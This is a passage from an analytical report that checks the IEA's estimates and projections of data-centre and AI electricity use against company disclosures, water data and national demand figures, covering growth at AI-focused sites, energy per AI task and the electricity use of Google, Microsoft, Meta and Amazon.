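The annex rounds regional figures to whole terawatt-hours, so Europe's increase of 4 TWh could be anything from 3 to 5 TWh before rounding. Rounding cannot explain China's shortfall, but the way the agency divides the world's equipment among regions might. If the agency assigned to the United States some equipment that went elsewhere, its figures would overstate both the American lead and China's shortfall, while the world total would hardly change.

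The agency added project databases to this step in 2026. They do not seem to have distorted the comparison, since the 2024 figures for the United States, China and Europe are the same in both annexes.

### Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand

World electricity demand grew by about 3%, or around 800 TWh, in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres contributed 70 TWh of that increase, or almost 9%. Transport contributed over 10%, mainly because of electric vehicles.

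This share also agrees with the IEA's April 2025 projection that data centres would account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. That is about twice their share of growth over the previous decade, which the agency put at around 4%.

The IEA had projected that data centres' electricity use would grow more than four times as fast as use in all other sectors. In 2025 their use grew about six times as fast, by 17% against roughly 2.7%. One reason is that growth in other demand slowed. World demand grew by 3% in 2025, down from the IEA's figure of 4.4% for 2024, though still slightly above the 2.8% average of the previous decade. India's demand rose by only 1.4%, after four years of growth above 6%, because an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and for pumping water on farms. In Southeast Asia, where the weather was also milder, growth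 fell from 8.6% to 3%. Growth in Chinese industry's use slowed from 5.1% in 2024 to 3.7%.

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that growth in electricity demand will pick up again, averaging 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, or about 1,100 TWh a year. If data centres add an average of 92 TWh a year, as the Base Case requires, they will account for about 8% of that growth. Their share of the growth would be roughly the same as in 2025, even though their own use would double.

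That forecast puts world electricity demand in 2025 at 28,200 TWh, and the IEA's later *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts it at 28,600 TWh. The two estimates differ by 400 TWh, almost six times the year's growth in data-centre use. However, both releases give 3% for the growth in demand in 2025, so the share of almost 9% does not depend on which total is correct.

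China's electricity demand rose by 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, and data centres accounted for only 15 TWh of that, or 3%. The agency expects demand there to grow by about 2,600 TWh by 2030. In the Base Case, data centres account for 160 TWh of that, or 6%, so their share of growth would have to double to match the projection.

The European Union's electricity demand grew by about 1%, or roughly 25 TWh. The IEA's figure for data centres covers a larger area, which includes the United Kingdom, Norway and Türkiye. Even if the entire 4 TWh increase in data-centre use had been in the EU, it would have been about a sixth of the EU's growth.

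The IEA found that data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. Total US demand rose by about 2%, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade. In April 2025 the IEA had projected that data centres would account for nearly half of the country's growth to 2030, so the first year closely matches that projection. The agency's newer forecast is almost the same, with data centres accounting for about 50% of an increase of more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030. That share is about 210 TWh, close to the 202 TWh of growth still projected for US data centres in the Base Case over the same period.

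The match for a single year is partly luck, because data centres' share of demand growth also depends on how much other electricity use grows. In 2024, a hot summer helped push American demand up by 2.8%, and data centres added an estimated 29 TWh, about a quarter of the increase. In 2025, a cold winter raised demand for heating, but total growth was lower and data centres added 12 TWh more than they had the year before. In a mild year, their share could rise well above half even if their own growth stayed the same.

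## Electricity use by AI-focused data centres

AI-focused data centres accounted for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025. The IEA estimates that their use rose by 50% that year, about three times the growth rate of the whole sector. It gives no total in terawatt-hours with this estimate, but its other figures allow a rough calculation.

### Three measures of AI's electricity use

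In April 2025 the IEA projected that electricity use by accelerated servers would grow by 30% a year to 2030, against 9% for conventional servers. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites the agency's estimates that in 2024 accelerated servers used about 24% of the electricity used by all servers and about 15% of the electricity used by data centres. Data centres used 416 TWh that year, so accelerated servers used about 62 TWh. At 30% growth a year, that would rise to about 300 TWh in 2030.

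This measure leaves out cooling, storage and network equipment, as well as AI models that run on ordinary processors. It also includes some work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulations.

The measure for AI-focused data centres covers the electricity used by everything in the building, including cooling and conventional servers. It excludes accelerated servers elsewhere, such as a few racks of GPUs in a university's own server room. The IEA does not specify how many accelerated servers make a site AI-focused.

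AI's electricity use can be measured by task, such as answering a prompt, generating an image or training a model. Estimates exist for single tasks, but the IEA says a lack of data on commercial models makes it hard to estimate the total for AI. Measurements of single tasks may leave out cooling and the power that idle servers draw. Some AI tasks run on phones, cars and robots rather than in data centres.

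Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. This figure does not measure how much AI use grew or whether each task needed more electricity.

### From "more than quadruple" to "triple"

In 2025, the IEA projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would more than quadruple. In its April 2026 press release, it projected that this use would triple. The lower multiple is not a downgrade, because it is measured from a starting point one year later.

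The first chapter of the 2026 IEA report is more exact than the press release. It projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will grow "more than threefold" from 2025 to 2030, to around 465 TWh. Since use also rose 50% in 2025, the total increase from 2024 to 2030 would be more than 4.5-fold.

The projection for AI-focused data centres has probably changed little, like the projection for the total. The 2025 projection for accelerated servers implies a 4.8-fold rise over the same six years, and use by AI-focused sites should grow at a similar rate. The new figures could still include an upward revision, because "more than quadruple" might have meant only 4.2-fold.

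### How much electricity AI-focused sites used

If use rises "more than threefold" to 465 TWh, as the IEA projects, it was below 155 TWh in 2025. Dividing by 1.5 gives an upper limit of about 103 TWh for 2024. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, wrote instead that use was poised to triple to 465 TWh, which would put 2025 use at exactly 155 TWh.

IEA slides from June 2026 allow a second estimate. They show electricity use by conventional data centres growing by 40% between 2025 and 2030. In the Base Case, these sites use 480 TWh in 2030 (the total of 945 TWh minus 465 TWh for AI-focused sites). Dividing 480 TWh by 1.4 gives 343 TWh for conventional sites in 2025, which leaves 142 TWh of that year's 485 TWh total for AI-focused sites.

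The table compares the two estimates. All of its figures are derived, and the IEA has not published them in this form.

| | AI-focused use exactly triples by 2030 | Other sites' use grows by 40% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused sites, 2024 | 103 TWh | 95 TWh |
| AI-focused sites, 2025 | 155 TWh | 142 TWh |
| Increase in 2025 | 52 TWh | 47 TWh |
| Share of the 69 TWh rise in the total | 75% | 69% |
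| Other sites, 2024 | 313 TWh | 321 TWh |
| Other sites, 2025 | 330 TWh | 343 TWh |
| Growth of other sites in 2025 | 5.5% | 7% |

The second estimate depends on how the agency rounded its figures. If "40%" was rounded from a value between 35% and 45%, AI-focused sites used between 129 and 154 TWh in 2025.

On either estimate, AI-focused sites accounted for roughly 70% to 75% of the sector's growth in electricity use in 2025, although they used less than a third of the total. In the Base Case, their share rises to almost half by 2030. Electricity use at all other sites grew by about 5.5% to 7% in 2025, compared with the sector's average of 10% a year between 2015 and 2024.

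### Buildings or servers

The IEA describes AI-focused data centres as a kind of building, but its model is based on the number of servers. The annex tables of the 2026 report have no row for AI-focused sites. The agency may therefore have worked out their electricity use from the number of accelerated servers.

The figures are consistent with this. If accelerated servers used 24% of server electricity in 2024, and the agency assigned them the same share of cooling, storage and networks, they would account for 24% of 416 TWh, or 100 TWh, which is between the two derived estimates for that year. For 2030, the growth rates and shares in the April 2025 projection imply that accelerated servers will use 48% to 50% of server electricity, and 465 TWh is 49% of the total. The chart that accompanies the 465 TWh figure in the IEA report also has the label "Server type".

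This is an inference, and the match could be a coincidence. But the difference affects what the 50% means. If the figure covers servers and their share of overheads, it measures growth in AI hardware fairly directly. If it covers whole buildings, some of the growth could come from reclassification. For example, if an operator filled half of an old site with GPUs, the site might be reclassified as an AI-focused data centre, and all the electricity it already used would move into that category.

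### Growth of 50% against the projection

The IEA published no projection for AI-focused sites in 2025 alone, so the comparison again requires a reconstructed path. A fourfold rise over six years requires constant growth of 26% a year. If electricity use instead rises by the same amount every year, it grows by 50% in the first year, because each annual increase is half the starting level. For a 4.5-fold rise, the two rates are 28% and 58%.

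Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by an estimated 50%, towards the top of the projected range. Total data-centre electricity use was nearer the bottom of its range. It stayed close to the projected path because rapid growth at AI-focused sites made up for slower growth elsewhere.

The 50% growth estimate for AI-focused data centres is less certain than the 17% estimate for the sector as a whole. Much of the AI equipment was new in 2025, while most servers in conventional data centres had been running for years, so an error in estimating that year's shipments has a greater effect on the AI figure. If AI-focused sites added 15% less electricity use in 2025 than the IEA estimates, their growth would be about 43% instead of 50%. Errors of that size are plausible because shipments of AI chips are hard to count.

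Satellite images provide some evidence that does not depend on shipment data. The IEA uses them to track "AI factories", its term for cutting-edge data centres designed specifically for AI, and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to slightly more than doubling every year. These sites are only the newest part of the AI-focused group, and new buildings may stand partly empty for a while, so the group's electricity use may not have grown as fast as the sites' capacity. Still, construction on this scale makes it unlikely that the 50% is a large overestimate.

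### The slowdown in the Base Case

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres would have to grow by about 25% a year from 155 TWh in 2025, or 27% a year from 142 TWh, to reach 465 TWh in 2030. Either rate is about half the 2025 growth rate. The table shows electricity use at each rate, starting from the higher estimate.

| Year | Growth of 25% a year (TWh) | Growth of 50% a year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
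| 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| 2026 | 193 | 233 |
| 2027 | 241 | 349 |
| 2028 | 300 | 523 |
| 2029 | 373 | 785 |
| 2030 | 465 | 1,177 |

If electricity use at AI-focused data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate, by 2028 it would pass the level the IEA projected for 2030. Even starting from 142 TWh, it would still reach 480 TWh in 2028. By 2030, these sites alone would use more electricity than the Base Case projects for all data centres.

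AI-focused data centres can install as much new equipment as before, or more, while the growth rate of their electricity use falls. In the Base Case, their use rises by an average of 62 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with about 50 TWh in 2025, and by over 90 TWh in 2030. But the projected growth rate halves almost at once, so figures for 2026 will be a better test of the AI part of the Base Case than those for 2025 were.

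### Why shipments can double while electricity use triples

The slowdown comes from projected shipments of accelerator chips. In the Base Case, annual shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year, in line with projections from the research firm Omdia.

Electricity use can grow faster than shipments because it depends on all the accelerators in operation, including those shipped in earlier years. As a simplified example, suppose that each unit draws the same power and runs for five years, and that shipments grew by 50% a year until 2025, when they reached 100 units, and by 17% a year after that.

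- In 2025, the units in use are those shipped from 2021 to 2025: 20 + 30 + 44 + 67 + 100, or 261.
- In 2030, they are those shipped from 2026 to 2030: 117 + 137 + 161 + 188 + 220, or 823.

The number of units in use grows 3.2-fold while yearly shipments grow 2.2-fold. Even if shipments had stayed at 100 units a year after 2025, the number in use would have nearly doubled, to 500. Much of the growth projected for AI-focused sites therefore requires only that shipments continue at about the 2025 rate.

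Continued growth of 50% a year is a much more demanding assumption, because shipments would also have to keep growing at that rate, reaching 7.6 times their 2025 level by 2030. A shortage of memory chips makes this especially difficult in the first few years.

The example leaves out changes in power per chip, but the IEA also gives the additions in gigawatts, which avoids this problem. In the Base Case, companies add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling or conventional servers. At the agency's average capacity factor of 48%, 20 GW of servers would use about 84 TWh a year, excluding cooling. Some of the new servers will replace older machines, so the net increase is smaller.

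### Less energy for each task

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half, although the IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years.

The agency's more specific figures account for part of that rate. The computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Leading AI chips have also performed 30% to 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year. Together, these gains cut the energy needed for a given level of performance about fourfold a year.

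The rest has to come from the way companies run their models. One method is batching, in which a chip processes several users' requests at once. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that batching could halve the electricity used per task. Companies can also store and reuse earlier results, or send simple requests to smaller models. Google reported that the energy used per prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. A tenfold yearly improvement is therefore plausible for a heavily optimised service, but there is less evidence that AI use as a whole has improved at that rate.

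Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task. If energy per task had fallen to a tenth of its previous level in 2025 while total use rose by half, AI systems would have had to perform 15 times as many tasks. The IEA reports that the number of active users at major AI providers tripled over about a year and that revenue rose fivefold. With three times as many users, each would have had to generate about five times as many tasks.

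A change in the kind of task can have the same effect. Suppose a service handles 1,000 text prompts at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) each, or 300 Wh in total. A year later, text prompts need only a tenth as much energy, but 10 of the 1,000 requests now go to an AI agent that uses 50 Wh per request. The remaining 990 text prompts use about 30 Wh and the agent uses 500 Wh, so the total has risen by 77% even though text prompts have become more efficient.

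Lower costs also encourage people to use AI more, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

The IEA's server-based calculation does not use any of these task-level figures directly. A server that draws the same power uses the same amount of electricity even if it answers twice as many prompts. Efficiency gains reduce the total only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or leaving more of them idle, and in 2025 companies bought more servers.

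### What companies and researchers have measured

The table shows estimates of energy per task from the two IEA reports. The estimates come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 | Google, 2025 |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Median query to a model with over 200 billion parameters | 0.34 | Microsoft Research estimate, 2025 |
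| Text from an open model with 70 billion parameters | 0.05 | Standard benchmark, GPU only |
| One image | 1.7 | IEA test published in 2025, GPU only |
| Six-second video | 115 | IEA test published in 2025, GPU only |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 | IEA calculation, GPU only |

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is a median, so a small number of long requests could greatly increase total electricity use without changing it. The figure also covers only text prompts. OpenAI's figure is an average, which is more useful for estimating total use but changes as people use the service differently. The IEA expects that a comparable query already uses less energy than the companies disclosed in 2025.

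Measured electricity use also depends on test conditions. In tests for its 2025 report, the IEA found that another open model with 70 billion parameters used 4 to 5 Wh for a text task, up to 100 times the 0.05 Wh in the later benchmark. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in answer length and in how the tests grouped requests, since progress within a year is unlikely to explain so large a difference between models of the same size.

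### Agents

An AI agent breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and checks its own results. Each step usually requires at least one call to a language model, and later calls often process the results of earlier ones. A reasoning model adds computation by generating long intermediate text before each answer.

The IEA calculated the 50 Wh figure for an agent rather than measuring it. It took the electricity use of one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from a public benchmark run by the company Hugging Face. It then assumed a moderate task with four to six calls to the model, and scaled up the electricity use according to the amount of text the model would process and generate. The result is about 50 Wh with reasoning turned on and far lower without it. Fifty Wh is roughly 1,000 times the energy the same model uses for a simple answer,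 and enough to charge a phone about three times.

The agency presents the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Commercial services could need less energy, because the benchmark does not represent optimised operation. But an agent that works on a programming problem for hours makes many more than six calls. Agents can also run continuously while nobody is waiting for an answer, so human attention does not limit their use as it limits the number of chat prompts people send in a day.

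### What text prompts leave unexplained

The IEA also calculated how much electricity text prompts would use if people sent 10 billion a day, which is about as many as all internet searches worldwide and four times the number ChatGPT received in mid-2025. It assumed 1 Wh per prompt, around three times the OpenAI figure, to account for some heavier requests. This gives a total of about 3.6 TWh a year.

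The agency compares this with the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. It is less than 1% of that total. AI-focused sites are a closer comparison. They used 142 to 155 TWh on the derived estimates, and 10 billion queries a day would account for only about 2.5% of that.

Training does not obviously account for the gap either. In 2025 the IEA estimated that training 283 large AI models developed since 2020 had used about 1.7 TWh over roughly five years, including about 42 gigawatt-hours (0.042 TWh) for GPT-4. For models with enough data, it multiplied the equipment's maximum power by the length of the training run and by 84%, to allow for equipment running below full power. It estimated the others from the amount of computation or, where that was also unknown, from the average of the rest.

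That total excludes the experiments and abandoned runs that precede a finished model, as well as models missing from the database. Even if the true figure for training were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the 95 to 103 TWh that AI-focused sites used in 2024 alone. The IEA also says most of AI's energy use has "shifted decisively" from training to running finished models.

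Several other uses could account for the remainder:

- **AI inside other services.** Search engines, recommendation systems and customer support can run AI models without anyone typing a prompt, so these uses do not appear in counts of chatbot queries.
- **Video.** The 2025 IEA report estimated that 100 TWh would generate about 950 million hours of video. That is only 1% of the hours that Netflix viewers watched in the second half of 2024, so even modest use of video generation could require a lot of electricity.
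- **Agents and business use.** Public figures on the number of users and prompts may not include much of this work.
- **Idle servers.** Part of the electricity goes to equipment that is waiting for work.

The available data do not show how large each of these is. The IEA notes that no company that has published its energy use per prompt has given a comparable breakdown of how it will divide its planned capacity among different kinds of work.

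The IEA's projection starts from server shipments, so it does not need a forecast of what people will do with AI. The agency instead infers future use from investment and projected electricity use, which its slides say imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents".

AI-focused data centres are projected to use at least 310 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If agents accounted for all of this increase at 50 Wh per task, they would have to complete about 17 billion tasks a day, or about two for every person in the world. If energy per task fell tenfold, they would have to complete about 20 per person each day. Counting the electricity used by cooling and other equipment would lower these numbers somewhat, and longer tasks would lower them a lot.

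If that demand fails to appear, companies will eventually buy fewer servers. In the meantime, installed servers would still draw power while idle, so electricity use would fall less than the amount of work did.

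## What company reports, meters and other estimates show

Electricity records can reveal errors shared by the IEA's projection and its 2025 estimate, because the records do not depend on assumptions about servers. Large technology companies pay for the electricity they use, and most publish a yearly total.

When the IEA released its estimate of 485 TWh in April 2026, the latest company totals covered 2024. The agency put the electricity use of four hyperscalers in 2024 at 110 TWh, about a quarter of the world total. That figure was partly an estimate, because the agency had to infer the electricity use of Amazon Web Services (AWS) from its water use. Since then, figures for 2025 have come out for Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Amazon has released enough water data to allow a new estimate.

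### Electricity use at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's data centres used 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports an increase of 11.8 TWh in 2025, which brings the total to 42.6 TWh. Published growth rates differ slightly, partly because some cover only the data centres and others the whole company. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 38.4% for the data centres, while Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* gives 37% for the company's total demand.

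Microsoft used 37.0 TWh in the year to June 2025, up from 29.8 TWh the year before, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed the company-wide total for the latest year and found no reason for a material change. The review was much less thorough than a full examination and did not cover the company's breakdowns by region and site.

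Meta used 18.4 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reported from the company's next sustainability report that its electricity use rose by 35% in 2025, which implies about 24.9 TWh.

| Company | Coverage | Previous year (TWh) | Latest year (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
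| Google | Data centres, 2025 | 30.8 | 42.6 | 38% |
| Microsoft | Whole company, year to June 2025 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 24% |
| Meta | Whole company, 2025 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 35% |
| All three | | 79.0 | 104.5 | 32% |

Including offices makes little difference. Google's offices and other facilities used only about 1.3 TWh in 2024, or 4% of the company's total.

Microsoft's reporting year matters more, because it ended halfway through 2025. If the company's electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, it would have used about 41 TWh in calendar 2025. The three companies' combined growth would still be about 32%, because the previous year's figure would also be higher.

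### Faster growth than at the IEA's hyperscale sites

The three companies' electricity use grew by 32%, while the IEA estimates 20% growth for hyperscale sites. The two figures cover different sets of buildings. The companies also use leased data centres, some of which the IEA may count as colocation sites.

Leasing is especially important for Microsoft. The data centres it owns and operates used 15.9 TWh in the year to June 2025, which S&P Global (2026) puts at about 43% of the company's electricity use. Most of the other 21 TWh was probably used in leased data centres, since offices are unlikely to use that much. Owned sites account for over half of Microsoft's electricity use in North America but only about 13% in Asia.

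A fairer comparison therefore combines the IEA's hyperscale and colocation categories. Their combined electricity use rose 19%, from 310 TWh in 2024 to 370 TWh in 2025. It had also grown by about 19% in 2024, close to the IEA's figure of 20% for the four large companies. In 2025, however, electricity use at the companies that published figures grew much faster than in the combined categories.

One possible explanation is that growth slowed elsewhere. The IEA estimates, for example, that growth in China fell from 21% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. Businesses also move work from their own servers to the cloud, which raises the technology companies' electricity use by more than it raises the world total.

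Alternatively, the IEA's model may have underestimated an acceleration in data-centre electricity use. If the agency relied on a 2024 forecast of server shipments, and Google and Meta installed more equipment than the forecasters expected, its estimate for 2025 could be too low.

### Estimating Amazon's electricity use from water

Amazon does not publish its total electricity use. The other three companies account for about 80 TWh of the IEA's 110 TWh for 2024, which leaves about 30 TWh for AWS. Newer data on water suggest this estimate may be much too low.

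Amazon reported that its data centres withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) of water in 2025 and used 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the volume by the rate gives about 79 TWh of electricity. Amazon's *Water stewardship* specifies that the rate refers to the electricity used by computing equipment, so cooling and other overhead are extra. At Amazon's reported PUE of 1.14, the total would be about 90 TWh.

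The water data also give a rough estimate of growth in electricity use. Amazon's *2025 AWS Summary* reports that water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 20% from 2024, and Amazon says withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell by 2%. If both figures apply to the same sites, their computing equipment used about 22% more electricity (0.98 divided by 0.80 is 1.225). Because the published ratios are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from about 14% to 32%.

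If total electricity use grew 22% to reach 90 TWh in 2025, it was about 73 TWh in 2024, more than twice the amount left over in the IEA's figure. However, the two water figures may not cover the same buildings. Oladimeji (2026), in *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025*, notes that Amazon did not disclose water use at leased sites. AWS leased about as much data-centre and office space as it owned.

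If both water figures exclude leased sites, the 90 TWh estimate is too low. But Amazon says the 2.5 billion gallons covers its "entire global data center footprint". If that footprint includes leased sites and the 0.12-litre figure covers only owned ones, 90 TWh could be far too high.

Suppose, for example, that AWS used 30 TWh in 2024 and 22% more, or 37 TWh, in 2025. Its computing equipment would have used about 32 TWh, and 9.5 billion litres of water would work out at 0.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. That could be the average if half the computing were done at leased sites using about 0.46 litres per kilowatt-hour. Such a rate seems plausible, since Amazon gives the industry average as 0.84 litres.

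Two other pieces of evidence suggest that Amazon used well over 37 TWh in 2025. Amazon reports that it added more data-centre capacity that year than any other company, including over 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter. A full year at that pace would add 4.8 GW, which would use about 20 TWh a year at the IEA's average capacity factor. If Amazon's use had risen only from 30 to 37 TWh, the increase would have been about 60% of Google's, even though Amazon added more capacity. New buildings take time to fill, so this comparison is not conclusive.

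The second piece of evidence is an estimate by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who studies the environmental footprint of digital technology. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports the estimate, which is that the four companies' electricity demand grew between 2022 and 2025 by roughly twice New York City's annual consumption. The city uses around 50 TWh a year, so the increase would be about 100 TWh. Google, Microsoft and Meta account for somewhat more than 50 TWh of that, which leaves over 40 TWh for Amazon. Amazon's use could not have grown that much if its 2025 total were only 37 TWh. However, De Vries-Gao also had to estimate Amazon's use.

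### Why emissions are a poor substitute

Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025, but its electricity use may have risen by a different amount, because the emissions figure depends on how much clean energy the company buys. The figure also covers warehouses, offices and electric delivery vans as well as data centres.

Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased energy rose more than tenfold in the year to June 2025, while its electricity use rose by 24%. The clean electricity Microsoft pays for lowers this emissions figure, and the company stopped buying one type of short-term renewable certificate in February 2025. Its emissions rose by 21% when calculated instead from the average mix of power plants on its local grids.

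Google reported that its operational emissions fell 2% in 2025 while its electricity demand rose 37%.

### What remains for other operators

The table combines the three companies' figures with the two estimates for Amazon. It then subtracts the total from the IEA's estimate for hyperscale and colocation data centres to show the implied electricity use of all other companies in those categories.

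| | Lower Amazon estimate | Higher Amazon estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 37 TWh | 90 TWh |
| Four companies, 2024 | 110 TWh | 152 TWh |
| Four companies, 2025 | 142 TWh | 194 TWh |
| Growth of the four companies | 29% | 28% |
| Other hyperscale and colocation use, 2024 | 200 TWh | 158 TWh |
| Other hyperscale and colocation use, 2025 | 228 TWh | 176 TWh |
| Growth of the others | 14% | 11% |

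The uncertainty about Amazon changes the totals considerably but has little effect on the growth rates. The four companies' electricity use grew by almost 30%, compared with 20% in 2024. If the IEA's estimate is right, use by all other hyperscale and colocation operators grew by only 11% to 14%.

That is possible. The group includes Chinese technology companies and many colocation sites with ordinary business customers, but also "neo-clouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which are newer companies that rent out computing for AI. If these companies expanded as quickly as Google or Meta, the remaining operators must have grown even more slowly.

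The higher Amazon estimate would not by itself mean that the IEA's world total of 485 TWh is too low, because the IEA did not get that total by adding up company reports. The higher estimate could mean that Amazon owns more of the world's servers, rather than that there are more servers.

### Growth by region

Microsoft is also useful for checking the IEA's regional figures, because it publishes its electricity use by region.

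| Region | Year to June 2024 (TWh) | Year to June 2025 (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 16.6 | 20.9 | 26% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 8.3 | 10.0 | 21% |
| Asia | 4.4 | 5.5 | 26% |
| Latin America | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12% |

Microsoft's electricity use in North America grew at close to the 22% that the IEA estimates for all data centres in the United States. The gap is much wider in Europe, where the IEA estimates that data centres' use grew by only 6%, or 4 TWh, while Microsoft's use in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by 1.7 TWh. If all of Microsoft's increase had been in Europe, it would have accounted for more than 40% of the continent's growth, and use by other data centres would have risen by only about 4%.

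The comparison with Microsoft's figures gives some reason to suspect that the IEA's estimate for Europe is too low, though it is imperfect because Microsoft's region is larger and its reporting year ended six months earlier. Slow growth elsewhere in Europe is also plausible if businesses are closing their own server rooms and moving to cloud services.

By Microsoft's figures, three locations account for 93% of the electricity used by the data centres it owns in Europe: Dublin (1.31 TWh), Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands (1.29 TWh), and Gävle and Sandviken in Sweden (0.70 TWh). In the United States, the location that uses the most is Boydton, Virginia (3.11 TWh). Where Microsoft has no direct records of a site's electricity use, it estimates the figure from the site's capacity.

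National statistics based on electricity meters would test the regional estimates better than one company's accounts. Microsoft's figure of 1.31 TWh for Dublin, for example, leaves out any buildings the company leases there. Metered statistics work well for large, separate data centres, but a hospital's server room usually shares a meter with the rest of the building, so statisticians cannot easily identify its electricity use. A metered total would therefore tend to miss part of the enterprise category, to which the IEA assigns 115 TWh worldwide.

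The company evidence is weakest for China. Microsoft lists no owned data centres in mainland China, and the Asian sites that S&P Global describes for Google are in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan. The four companies' reports therefore offer almost no way to check the IEA's estimate of 117 TWh for China, nearly a quarter of the world total.

### What national electricity totals can test

Figures for total electricity demand also put some limits on estimates of how fast data centres' use grew. Utilities meter most of the electricity they sell, so national totals are more reliable than estimates for data centres alone.

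The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use in the United States rose by 41 TWh in 2025, about half of the growth in the country's demand. This implies that total demand rose by around 80 TWh. The agency attributes 80% of the growth, or about 65 TWh, to buildings, a category that includes data centres. Homes, shops, offices and all other buildings therefore account for about 24 TWh of the growth.

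If data centres had instead added 65 TWh, other buildings would have used no more electricity than in 2024. This is unlikely, because the winter was colder and heating needs rose by nearly 10%. The US increase was therefore probably no more than about 25 TWh above the IEA's estimate.

National totals are less useful for ruling out a smaller increase. If data centres had added only 20 TWh, other buildings would have added about 45 TWh, and the cold winter could explain part of the difference. Demand growth is also a poor guide to the level of data-centre use, because an error of the same size in both years would leave the growth unchanged.

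Grid records may also become less complete as data centres build their own power plants. Meta took more than 99% of its electricity from the grid in 2024. Harder reports that Ohio regulators have since approved a 200-megawatt gas plant for the company's data centres and that a 521-megawatt gas project for Meta is under construction in Utah.

### A second estimate of cooling and other overhead

Amazon's sustainability report can be used to check another part of the IEA's calculation. It lists a PUE of 1.14 for Amazon, almost the same as the IEA's 2025 average of 1.13 for hyperscale sites. It also includes industry averages from IDC, which are 1.25 for public cloud services and 1.63 for data centres that businesses run on their own premises.

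The IEA's figures for hyperscale and colocation sites together imply a PUE of 1.27, close to IDC's average for public cloud. For enterprise sites, however, the IEA uses 1.89, much higher than 1.63.

Applying IDC's averages to the IEA's figures for computing equipment gives about 463 TWh for 2025, 22 TWh less than the IEA's estimate. Most of the difference comes from enterprise sites, whose use falls from 115 to 99 TWh. The categories do not match exactly, since many colocation customers do not provide cloud services. IDC also supplies the IEA's shipment data, so it is not fully independent of the IEA, but its averages show that the IEA's estimate could be too high as well as too low.

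### Disagreements between estimates

Some estimates of data-centre electricity use differ because they cover different things. A total that includes cryptocurrency mining, which takes place in large buildings full of specialised computers, will be higher than one limited to ordinary data centres and AI. Estimates can also differ in whether they include small server rooms or the telecommunications networks outside data centres.

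Estimates also differ because researchers use different methods. Some, including the IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, count servers and make assumptions about how heavily they are used. Adding up company reports avoids those assumptions but leaves out operators that publish nothing, which server counts include.

A third approach uses the capacity of known data centres. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) cites a ranking of 15 companies by the financial firm Jefferies, in which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have about two-thirds of the group's power capacity. If the other 11 used their capacity as heavily as these four, all 15 would have used roughly 210 to 290 TWh in 2025, depending on the estimate for Amazon. Operators outside the ranking would then account for 40% to 57% of the IEA's world total.

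The IEA and the Berkeley researchers use models that share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Some of Smith and colleagues' revisions to the Berkeley model raised its estimate and others lowered it, so criticism of one assumption does not show whether the total is too high or too low.

Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, which Axios says exceeded the outer bounds of the growth De Vries-Gao modelled in a 2023 paper. This shows that forecasts can be too low, but it is not direct evidence against the 485 TWh figure, because Google is one of the fastest-growing companies in the sector and has since reported its actual use.

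The IEA acknowledges data on the sector "remain patchy". It plans to update its projections regularly and has asked technology companies for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures".

### Calls for companies to publish more

Researchers were asking for better data before the IEA published its estimate. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) argued that companies faced few requirements to record energy or water use accurately, and that decision-makers needed this information to understand AI's environmental effects.

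In June 2026, the United Nations announced an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. The next month, Secretary-General António Guterres called on technology companies to disclose the "full footprint" of their data centres, including carbon, water and land use. Axios reported at the time that there was no common reporting standard and that no law required companies to publish many of the relevant figures.

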